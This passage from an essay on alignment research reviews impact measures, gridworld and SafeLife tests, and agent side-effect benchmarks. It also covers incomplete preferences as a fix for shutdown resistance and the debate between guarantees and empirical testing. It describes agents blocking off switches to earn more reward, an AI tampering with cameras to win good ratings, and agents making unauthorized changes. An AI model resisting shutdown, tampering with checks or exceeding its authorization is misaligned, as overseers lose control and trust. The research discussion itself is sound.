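Adding goals can also change the result. If the developer triples the set by adding goals that neither of the first two paths affects, the average change for each path falls to a third of its previous value. With a weight of 0.5, the path that breaks the vase now scores 4.17 and the detour scores 3.92.

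Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, say that attainable utility preservation (AUP) offers no principled way to choose the weight on its side-effect penalty. Their method raises the weight after each observed failure and lowers it after safe actions.

### Choosing a comparison state

Both measures also need a comparison state, which researchers call a baseline, as they do in attribution. Krakovna and colleagues show how each of the obvious choices can go wrong:

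| Comparison state | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | Sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent takes it off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. It collects the reward and puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it. |
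| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent puts a vase on the belt. By the time the vase breaks, the comparison state also contains a broken vase. |

Both teams prefer the last option, called *stepwise inaction*. To fix its problem with delayed effects, they run two simulations in which the agent does nothing from now on, one with its latest action and one without it. The vase breaks only in the simulation with the action, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

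Even so, doing nothing can be a poor comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A penalty measured against that crash wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare an agent with one that always leaves the decision to a human. The proposal concerns performance, not side effects, but its comparison would make more sense for the car.

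### Turner's desiderata

In 2018 Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, published a list of 16 desiderata for impact measures. They fall into five groups:

- *Generality.* The measure works with any goal, in any environment and under any way of representing the world, and it doesn't depend on human values.
- *Size.* The penalty grows with the size of an effect and with how hard it is to reverse.
- *Control.* The measure never makes the agent harder to correct. It penalizes plans that would do great damage if someone switched the agent off halfway, and people can know the maximum impact before they switch the agent on.
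- *No loopholes.* The agent has no incentive to undo its good work, to stop other people from changing things, to get them to do its damage for it, or to build a successor without the penalty. The measure catches every action with a large impact, including ones nobody thought of.
- *Plausibility.* The concept is natural, the design is reasonable without special fixes, and a computer can calculate the penalty efficiently.

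Commenters liked many of these criteria but had trouble turning them into axioms. One didn't know how to formalize them well enough to check whether a measure satisfied them. Turner replied that some were obvious from a measure's design and that others could be proved, but conceded that "natural" and "efficient" were subjective.

The same commenter then proposed a useless measure that seemed to satisfy almost the whole list. If an agent can earn at most 1, earns 0 by doing nothing, and is penalized 2 for any other action, it never acts. This flat penalty doesn't grow with the size of an effect, but adding 2 to a penalty that does grow would fix that, and the agent still wouldn't act. Turner's list had no requirement that the agent be able to do anything useful. Only the naturalness item clearly counted against the flat penalty, but the commenter found that penalty more natural than AUP.

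People also disagreed about whether some desiderata were desirable. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is clearly bad. But suppose an agent's plan for cooling a data centre would double the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and the agent also builds machines to remove the excess. One commenter wanted the agent to clean up like this. Turner found the plan fairly reasonable as long as nothing went wrong with the machines, but didn't want clever offsetting to make a high-impact plan look like a low-impact one. Turner was unsure where to draw the line between good and bad offsetting.

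### Whether a measure can ignore human values

The commenter who proposed the flat penalty also argued that no impact measure can have all three of these properties:

1. It doesn't depend on human values.
2. It prevents every catastrophe.
3. It leaves the agent able to do useful work.

Values determine what counts as a catastrophe. In a world where people cared enormously about humans being the best at the board game Go, building AlphaGo, the program that beat the top human players, would be a catastrophe, but in our world it was an achievement. The physical effects are much the same in both worlds, so a measure that ignores values must treat them alike. It must therefore either permit a catastrophe in that world or forbid useful work in ours.

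The commenter did not present this as a proof. The example shows at most that no single measure can suit every possible set of values, but designers need one that suits people's actual values.

Turner first replied, roughly, that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to get what they want, while an agent that wins at Go leaves people able to switch it off and carry on. Turner asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact and hadn't yet seen one. Another commenter suggested extreme suffering inside a computer simulation, which might change little in the outside world. Turner agreed that impact measures don't address that case but considered it a separate problem.

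Turner also argued that AUP takes some account of values without having to learn them. If people would shut the agent down for doing something they hate, doing it changes the agent's ability to pursue its goals, so AUP penalizes it. The first commenter replied that if AUP works mainly because of this effect, the measure does depend on values. It also protects people only from things they notice and can respond to.

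Finally, Turner warned that it is easy to confuse "this can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it". Researchers had wrongly thought that some earlier problems with impact measures were unsolvable.

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, was willing to give up the first property. A measure that uses random goals in the real world might mostly track things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Filtering these out probably requires some knowledge of what people care about, so Krakovna suspected that a measure can't be both useful and entirely independent of values. (Turner answered that the proposed real-world version of AUP scores the agent's observations, not the state of the world.)

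Krakovna didn't think independence from values mattered much, as long as designing an impact measure is easier than teaching an AI system human values in full. This seems the most reasonable way to resolve the conflict. Turner wanted independence so that the safety penalty would still work if the agent had learned the wrong values, and a penalty that relies only on a few simple facts about what people care about keeps most of that benefit. For example, an agent might infer from an intact vase in a busy room that people have taken care not to break it.

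### What replaced the list

On 31 July 2020 Turner added a note to the list that withdrew support for using it to grade impact measures. Turner had already said that the list should no longer guide the research, although the three conflicting properties were about right. One reason was that people arguing about a desideratum were really arguing about whether it would lead to good results, and each probably had different results in mind.

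The replacement starts from what people mean by "a big deal". In Turner's later account, an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but have almost no impact on anyone.

Turner also proposed judging designs by how they affect the process of correcting an AI system. Designers specify a goal, see what the agent does and revise the goal. This process fails if the agent makes what they want impossible or much harder to achieve, or if it gains so much power that they can't correct it, so a good design avoids both.

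This is easier to argue about than 16 separate requirements, but it doesn't settle which formula to use. AUP measures changes in the agent's abilities, while the new account is about people's abilities. A robot that locks everyone out of a building and keeps the key reduces what people can do but hardly changes its own abilities, since it can still reach every room.

### Tests in small worlds

Both teams tested their measures in *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. The agent sees the task reward, and a hidden score records whether it also behaves as the designers want.

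Krakovna and colleagues built test worlds from the sushi and vase examples and added an existing one, in which the shortest path to the goal permanently pushes a box into a corner. Stepwise inaction worked as the comparison state in all three worlds, with either relative reachability or an attainable-utility penalty. The simpler penalty for being unable to return to the comparison state failed the box test with every comparison state.

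On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. Only the box world shows that a penalty can prevent harm. The other two mainly check that the penalty itself doesn't cause harm.

Turner and colleagues used five worlds and changed one design choice at a time:

| Behaviour to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
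| Pushing a crate into a corner | No penalty |
| Bumping into a person | No penalty |
| Disabling the off switch | No penalty, relative reachability, AUP with the starting state, AUP that penalizes only losses, AUP that looks one step ahead |
| Rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability, AUP compared with never having acted |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with the starting state |

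The full version of AUP passed all five tests, and relative reachability passed three. But Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used stepwise inaction and penalized gains. The tests therefore support those two design choices more than they support measuring goals instead of states.

The researchers built these worlds around failures they already knew about, so a design meant to avoid those failures ought to pass. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding them "a bare minimum". They also tried eight penalty weights in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score. This shows a good weight exists, but a developer without the hidden score would have to find it some other way.

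Turner and colleagues used the same default penalty weight, λ = 0.67, in all five worlds. They found that with any weight above 1, the agent never finishes by reaching the goal. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to 0. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, so the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ.

### Tests in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It gets a reward for tasks such as building grey patterns, while the hidden score measures how much it disturbs green ones. To calculate this score, the testers compare the final positions of the green cells with the positions they would have had without the agent.

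Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. They then compared AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty, generally on four sets of eight levels, with five random seeds for each:

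| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

It is impressive that a single goal, chosen without any knowledge of green cells, protected them at all, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second experiment on the first task, AUP's default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%.

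A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation (AUP) when the task was to remove red cells or to build among more green ones. But the agent earned less reward with it, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. AUP's advantage is clearest in a world that changes by itself, as the real world does.

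Here too, the results depended on the weight and the auxiliary goal. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. When new cells appeared at random, AUP left 52% of the side effects with a random goal, compared with 39% with the learned one. On the other tasks, AUP with a random goal reduced side effects only slightly.

In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but AUP still caused fewer than training without a penalty, even when every episode used a new level. A larger limitation is that Turner's desiderata were meant for agents that could outwit their designers or resist correction. No agent in SafeLife can do either, so success there is weak evidence that AUP would restrain one that could.

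### Measuring human power

Newer work addresses the problem of the robot with the key by measuring people's abilities directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system whose own reward is the power of the people around it. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and the sum covers a wide range of possible goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit. The system doesn't need to know which goals the person actually has.

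Heitzig and Potham match each part of the formula to a property they want it to have. Goals that an action doesn't affect should make no difference to the comparison, and this requirement, together with some milder conditions, leads to a sum over goals. They also want people to have reliable options, so they require ζ to be greater than 1. For example, someone choosing between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, can try for any of four outcomes with a 1/2 chance of getting it. With ζ = 2, this gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits.

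The combined score for a group also favours equality. In its simplest form, it gets worse as the sum of 2^(−W) over everyone in the group grows. If W is 1 bit for one person and 3 bits for another, the sum is 0.625. If it is 2 bits for each, the sum is 0.5, so the equal split scores better.

These requirements don't fully determine the measure. Six options that each have a 60% chance of success count as more power than two certain ones if ζ is 2 (a sum of 2.16 against 2), but as less if ζ is 3 (1.30 against 2). Heitzig and Potham call their approach "partially axiomatic" and describe the choice of the logarithm as somewhat arbitrary. The measure also reflects value judgements, because it favours equality and reliability. But these are general principles that people can debate openly, and the system doesn't have to guess what each person wants.

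### Side effects of language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. In these tests, researchers can avoid relying on a general concept of impact by specifying what the agent may do in each task.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized, and a program counts any other change as a side effect. If the user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series counts as one.

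Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. Much of the total comes from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as unauthorized. On the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorized change.

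This test's designers wrote an answer key for every task, which is the work an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary. The test also measures whether actions were authorized, not whether they were harmful, so an unauthorized but helpful comment on a ticket counts as a side effect. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for harm itself, in coding agents that finish a harmless task but delete unrelated files or weaken access controls along the way.

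The penalty weight controls how much of its task an agent would give up to avoid a side effect, but neither result measures this. *HarvestBench* (2026) does, by making agents spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. The robot that takes the detour likewise gives up 1 point to keep the vase intact.

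## Checking an axiom before relying on it

Turner withdrew a list of desiderata for impact measures two years after posting it online. To catch such mistakes earlier, researchers can look for a case where an axiom gives an answer nobody wants, work out what would happen without the axiom, ask people whether they accept it, and make sure that evidence can still correct the method it selects.

### Cases where the axiom gives the wrong answer

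*Clustering* means sorting items into groups so that similar items end up together. A developer might cluster a million chatbot conversations to find out what people use the chatbot for. Nobody has the correct groups to compare with the result, so theorists have tried axioms. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distance between every two items and return a set of clusters. No such method satisfies all three of these axioms:

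- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
- *Richness*: for every possible grouping, there are distances that produce it.
- *Consistency*: the clusters stay the same if no distance within a cluster grows and no distance between clusters shrinks.

Consistency can require a method to keep a cluster that looks as if it should be split, even though the changes it describes seem only to strengthen the case for the existing clusters. Suppose four points, A, B, C and D, are all at a distance of 1 from one another, and a method puts them in one cluster. If the distances from A to B and from C to D shrink to 0.01, the points look like two tight pairs. Consistency still requires one cluster, because both of the distances that shrank are within the original cluster.

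The proof of the theorem uses the same kind of change. Suppose a method returns a single cluster for some set of distances, and pick any other set. Multiply the first set by a number so large that every distance in it exceeds every distance in the second. By scale invariance, the method still returns one cluster. Now shrink each distance to its value in the second set. By consistency, the answer is again one cluster. The method therefore returns one cluster for all distances, which violates richness. (Leaving the single cluster out of the richness axiom doesn't help. With four points, a longer argument shows that no method satisfying the other two axioms can return {A, B}, {C, D} for some distances and {A, B}, {C}, {D} for others.)

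According to *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024), Kleinberg questioned consistency in the original paper and described weaker versions that avoid the contradiction. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), removed the contradiction by applying the axioms to a score for how good a clustering is, rather than to the method that picks one. Consistency then requires only that the change doesn't make the clustering's own score worse, so another clustering may improve more and overtake it.

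One of their scores, *weakest link*, works like this. Moving between two points of a cluster may take several steps through other points, and the score looks for the longest step that can't be avoided. It then divides that step by the shortest distance between clusters, so lower is better. To apply it to the example, we need a second cluster, so let a fifth point, E, be at a distance of 4 from the others, and shrink the two distances to 0.1:

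| Clustering | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C, D}, {E} | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| {A, B}, {C, D}, {E} | 1/1 = 1 | 0.1/1 = 0.1 |

The first clustering is no worse than before, as the new axiom requires, but the second is now better. Weakest link satisfies the restated versions of all three axioms. Kleinberg's theorem is still true, but it no longer looks like a reason to think a theory of clustering is impossible.

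Ackerman and Ben-David also suggest two tests for any list of axioms. Methods that people already accept should satisfy all of them, and every obviously bad method should violate at least one. Kleinberg's axioms fail the first test because each excludes some ordinary clustering method. The three restated axioms fail the second because they all allow a score that doubles whenever two particular points are in different clusters. To rule it out, Ackerman and Ben-David added an axiom that forbids treating points differently based on their identity. The flat penalty that satisfied nearly all of Turner's list is a counterexample of the same kind as this score.

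A repaired axiom needs checking too. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) object in *Clustering Redemption* that the restated axiom never requires the best clustering to remain the best. They would require this whenever the natural number of clusters stays the same, so the best clustering may still change from one cluster to two pairs. The popular k-means method satisfies their axioms on data with well-separated clusters of similar size, but not in general. Their repair also relies on a formula for the natural number of clusters, and people can disagree about that formula too.

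*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a method return clusters within clusters. The result can then include both the group of four and the two pairs inside it. Infinitely many methods satisfy the paper's versions of the axioms, and those methods all agree on clusters that are far enough apart. Several standard methods, including average linkage and Ward's method, still don't satisfy the axioms. The axioms can therefore rule methods out, but choosing among the remaining methods requires some other reason.

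### What happens without the axiom

*Completeness*, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. (Attribution methods have a different axiom with the same name.) Bowling and colleagues point out that indifference is not the same as having no preference, and cite work on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared at all. They also note that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962.

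A small improvement to one option can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or has a *preferential gap*. Suppose someone can't choose between becoming a doctor or a pilot, and the doctor's salary then rises by a dollar. If they were indifferent, they should now prefer to become a doctor. If they still can't choose, they have a preferential gap.

The usual argument for completeness is that others can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose the agent owns A⁺, a slightly improved version of A, and has no preference between B and either of them. Someone offers B in exchange for A⁺, then A in exchange for B. The agent has no objection to either trade and ends up with A, which it likes less than A⁺. Johan Gustafsson defends arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

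The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the agent doesn't have to accept both trades. It can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A⁺, it refuses to trade B for A. It ends up with B, which it doesn't consider worse than A⁺, so it hasn't been exploited even though it still has a gap.

Under Thornley's rule, the agent's choice between A and B depends on what it gave up earlier. Gustafsson's arguments assume that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, and someone who accepts that assumption will reject the rule. So the dispute is now about whether a rational choice may also depend on options the agent has already given up. The threat of losing money can't settle this, because an agent that follows the rule doesn't lose any.

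Thornley also thinks incomplete preferences could be useful. *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they have no reason to influence when people switch them off. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because an agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long one prefers a slightly better long run to the short one, and so has a reason to prevent an early shutdown. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two runs, it still lacks a preference when one of them is slightly improved.

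Suppose a robot collects coins and has a 50% chance of being switched off after an hour. By spending one coin to block the switch, it can lower that chance to 10%:

| Action | Coins if it runs for one hour | Coins if it runs for two hours | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Block the switch | 2 | 7 | 6.5 |

A robot that maximizes expected coins blocks the switch. Under uncertainty, Thornley's agent also follows the principle of not choosing an action that is worse for every length of run. Blocking the switch costs a coin in both columns, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The agent is still useful because it prefers more coins to fewer for any given length of run.

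John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences tend not to last. They model an agent with such preferences as a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades will be available. One raises the first member's utility by 3 and lowers the second's by 1, and the other does the reverse. The member who stands to lose would veto either trade on its own. But if the members agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each can expect to gain 1. After enough agreements like this, the committee behaves as if it had complete preferences.

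This is a good reason to doubt that gaps in general will survive in a capable agent. It seems less of a problem for Thornley's design, where one member would care only about coins from one-hour runs and another only about coins from two-hour runs. They could bargain over coins, but neither would gain from making either length of run more likely.

An agent with no preference about shutdown might still block the off switch if doing so had no downside for it. Thornley thinks resisting shutdown will always have at least a small downside, which is plausible but hard to guarantee. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in gridworlds to collect coins efficiently while varying the length of their runs at random, but this doesn't show that a much more capable system would keep the same preferences.

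### Counting what an axiom excludes

Dropping an axiom lets in methods that it had excluded. Endriss and Schmidtlein propose measuring an axiom's *strength* by the share of all possible voting rules that it excludes. With three voters who must each choose one of two options, 81 of the 6,561 possible rules satisfy neutrality, so its strength is 1 − 81/6,561, or about 0.988. (Their paper gives 0.9375, which would be correct if the rules could not declare ties.)

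The count doesn't always match people's impressions of an axiom's strength. Neutrality requires a rule to treat the options alike, and Condorcet consistency requires that an option win if it beats every other in a majority vote. For an odd number of voters, Condorcet consistency is the stronger axiom when there are three options, but neutrality is stronger when there are four. Condorcet consistency looks more demanding because nearly every familiar voting rule is neutral.

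Strength can show which axiom does most of the work in a theorem, and Endriss and Schmidtlein suggest using the Shapley value to divide the credit among the axioms. But most possible voting rules are ones that nobody would propose, and the measure counts them the same as the others. It is more informative to look at the rules that come back. For May's theorem with three voters, dropping one axiom at a time has these effects:

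| Axiom dropped | Rules left besides majority rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | 6 | One voter decides alone, or one vote counts twice |
| Neutrality | 8 | x always wins, or x needs all three votes |
| Positive responsiveness | 8 | The minority wins, or every vote is a tie |

The numbers are almost the same, but the rules are not equally bad. Counting one vote twice could make sense if it is a doctor's vote on a medical question, but it is hard to think of a reason to let the minority win. Anonymity therefore needs the more careful defence of the two axioms, even though dropping it lets in fewer rules.

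### Whether people accept the axiom

If an axiom is justified by the claim that everyone finds it fair, researchers can test that claim. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) tested which of Shapley's axioms people respect by asking participants to divide money among three others. Each participant saw how much every pair would earn together and how much all three would earn, then split the full amount. They did this for seven sets of earnings, and their own pay didn't depend on their choices.

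The experiment had three versions. In one, the recipients earned their contributions by answering quiz questions. In another, they received the same contributions at random. In the third, the participants divided the fee of three imaginary musicians, with all amounts ten times as large. De Clippel and Rozen dropped 12 of the 286 participants for splitting unequally when the recipients' positions were identical, which left 274.

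Participants clearly rejected the dummy axiom, which says that someone who adds nothing should get nothing. In one set of earnings, recipients 1 and 2 could earn $60 together, and recipient 3 added nothing to any group. The Shapley value gives $30 each to the first two and nothing to the third. Participants gave recipient 3 an average of $11.34 in the quiz version and $13.00 in the random version. In the musician example, the musician who added nothing got $95 out of $600.

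Symmetry did much better. In the quiz version, recipients 1 and 2 got $24.30 and $24.36 on average. Additivity also held up fairly well. One test of it compared two sets of earnings that differed only in the total for all three recipients, which was $40 in one and $70 in the other. If people would split an extra $30 equally, additivity requires each recipient to get $10 more. These are the averages from the quiz version:

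| Recipient | Share of $40 | Share of $70 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17.70 | $27.71 | $10.01 |
| 2 | $11.42 | $21.57 | $10.15 |
| 3 | $10.88 | $20.72 | $9.84 |

Across all three versions, only one of the nine differences deviated significantly from the prediction. A second test of additivity failed in two of nine comparisons. The experiment could not test efficiency, because participants had to give away the whole amount.

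In games like these, any division that satisfies symmetry, additivity and efficiency is a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split. The average choices fit such a mixture closely. The Shapley value had a weight of about 37% in both the quiz and the random version, and 61% in the version with musicians.

These results may not extend to other games, because nobody in the experiment could earn anything alone. Other researchers varied what single players could earn in two online experiments with about 75 people each. Participants gave those amounts much more weight than the Shapley value does, and they violated additivity as well as the dummy axiom.

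Such experiments can show that an axiom isn't common sense, which matters if common sense was the argument for it. But the axiom could still be right, because most people could be mistaken about what is fair. The experiments also measure what people do, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices are Mistakes* (2022), asked people which axioms they wanted their choices between lotteries to satisfy, and later pointed out any violations. Many people then changed their choices to fit the axioms. If De Clippel and Rozen's participants had been asked whether they accepted the dummy axiom, they might likewise have changed their minds, or they might have said that the third person deserved something for taking part.

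Why people reject an axiom also affects where the result applies. Giving $11 to someone who contributed nothing may be kind, but kindness doesn't apply to pixels. An engineer who wants to know which inputs a model uses can therefore keep the dummy axiom, even if people reject it when sharing money. The experiment is more relevant to a company that wants to pay writers for the documents its AI agent relied on, and the company could repeat it with those writers.

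### Whether the chosen method can still be tested

An axiom can improve a method but also make it harder to check, as banks have seen with measures of financial risk. The 95% *value-at-risk* of an investment is the smallest amount such that the chance of losing more is at most 5%. Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. The chance of losing more than 0 is 4%, so its value-at-risk is 0.

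Suppose a bank holds two such bonds, and their losses are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses 100 is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. That is more than 5%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100, even though each bond has a value-at-risk of 0. If the bank instead held two copies of the same bond, it would have a 4% chance of losing 200 and a value-at-risk of 0. The bank can therefore lower its value-at-risk by diversifying less.

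Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for risk measures in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). One of them, *subadditivity*, requires that the risk of two investments together be no more than the sum of their separate risks. The bonds show that value-at-risk violates it. *Expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, satisfies all four axioms:

| Investment | Value-at-risk | Expected shortfall |
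|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent bonds | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two copies of one bond | 0 | 160 |

For one bond, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so its expected shortfall, the average loss over those cases, is 80. Expected shortfall correctly treats two independent bonds as less risky than two copies of the same bond.

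However, it is harder to find out who forecasts expected shortfall best. For value-at-risk, one can charge forecasters 19 cents for each dollar by which the actual loss exceeds their forecast, and 1 cent for each dollar by which it falls short. In the long run, forecasting the true value-at-risk minimizes the charge. Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that no scoring rule does the same for expected shortfall.

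The bond helps explain why. Its expected shortfall is 80, and so is that of an investment that is certain to lose 80. If a scoring rule worked, 80 would be the best forecast for both. If a coin toss decides which of the two investments a bank gets, the expected score of any forecast is the average of its expected scores for the two investments, so 80 would still be the best forecast. But the bank now has a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 80. The worst 5% of cases are 2% with a loss of 100 and 3% with a loss of 80, so the expected shortfall is (2 × 100 + 3 × 80)/5 = 88. No scoring rule can make both 80 and 88 the best forecast.

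Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2016) that if forecasters report value-at-risk and expected shortfall together, some scoring rules make the true pair the best forecast. This resolves the example, because the two investments have different values-at-risk, 0 and 80, so the best forecasts for them are different pairs. The remedy is partial because many such scoring rules exist, and two of them can rank two imperfect forecasters differently.

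Despite Gneiting's result, a bank can still test its expected shortfall forecasts by checking whether its losses on bad days are, on average, about as large as it predicted. The result rules out one way of comparing forecasters, which matters most when regulators or managers have to choose between rival models. International banking rules now base a bank's capital requirement for trading on expected shortfall, but they still test the bank's models by counting how often losses exceed value-at-risk.

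Researchers who choose an alignment method by its axioms may find that choice harder to check than a bank would. A bank eventually learns how much it lost, but a developer who uses STARC to approximate human values never sees the true reward.

### Making decisions and judging them

Even checking whether a decision obeyed an axiom can go wrong. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, describe a decision as a case, a rule and the outcome the rule gives in that case. An axiom can apply to any of these or to a combination. They show that with some combinations, a decision made using an axiom violates that same axiom.

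Suppose a company adopts this principle for its chatbot: "For routine requests, use the rule *always answer*. For risky requests, use the rule *always refuse*." Developers who follow it build a chatbot that answers routine requests and refuses risky ones. An auditor then looks at a routine request and asks whether the chatbot used the rule *always answer*. It didn't, because it would have refused a risky request. It doesn't use *always refuse* for risky requests either, because it answers routine ones, so every decision violates the principle that the developers followed.

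The company can avoid the paradox here by stating the principle in terms of outcomes: "Answer routine requests and refuse risky ones." Abramowitz and Mattei show that the paradox can't arise from an axiom that concerns only the rule, or only the case and the outcome. But people sometimes care about the rule itself. Suppose a committee picks the option that beats every other in a majority vote if there is one, and uses the Borda count otherwise. After a vote with no such option, the committee might tell a member who insists on the Borda count that the Borda count decided. The member gets the winner they wanted, but the explanation is misleading, because the committee would have ignored the Borda count if one option had beaten every other.

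The distinction also limits what an auditor can learn from a system's behaviour. "This outcome must be Pareto optimal" is an axiom about one case and its outcome, so an auditor can check it by looking at that decision. "The rule must always give Pareto-optimal outcomes" is an axiom about the rule. One bad decision shows that a system violates it, but to show that it holds, the auditor has to know what the system would do in every case.

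## Dividing effort between theorems and tests

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees before AI systems become much more capable, because no test can cover every case. Others think the quickest way to find out what needs guaranteeing is to build systems and watch how they fail.

### The case for guarantees first

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, so they can miss failures that attackers find by searching for them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A capable system might also recognize a test and behave well only then. Search can also turn a failure too rare to appear in 2,000 samples into one that affects most requests, as the example of choosing among 1,000 answers showed.

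A long record without failures is also limited evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a driverless car with a million failure-free miles probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three failures per million miles. That bound also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may start driving more aggressively around driverless cars.

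They want developers to provide three things instead. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Their precedent is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. (Engineers presumably learned from the collapses too, so bridges are also an example for the other side.)

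Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doesn't expect a literal proof of safety, but he also starts from the worst case. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes alternating between inventing a training method and inventing a plausible story in which that method produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the method if he finds even one such story.

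For example, developers could train an AI to predict what cameras will show after each possible plan, have people rate the predicted videos, and carry out the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show something people like. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen, but the story is consistent with what we know, so he keeps looking for a better method.

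Christiano gives three reasons why looking for plausible ways an alignment method could fail might be easier than studying real systems. Thinking of one failure takes less time than measuring typical behaviour, researchers can use extreme toy cases, and a method that survives this search should work whatever future AI looks like. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

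### The case for iterating on real systems

The usual worry about this approach is that theory can go wrong when nothing corrects it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says there are too many possible systems and failures to explore "from the armchair alone". Researchers who try may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic therefore wants to test and revise its ideas against evidence from training and evaluating real models. It calls this evidence "ground truth", though much of it consists of test scores that are only proxies for the right answers.

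*Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is the most detailed recent defence of empirical checks. Leike's main measure is an automated audit, in which one model tries to make the tested model misbehave and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved considerably on this measure between May and November 2025. Simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one type of misbehaviour, in which an agent works against the people it serves. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests, the model noticed them less and also misbehaved less, which is evidence that the improvement wasn't just the result of models getting better at noticing tests.

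Leike concedes that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. Once people can't, improving the audit score will be like optimizing a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

### Where the two sides still disagree

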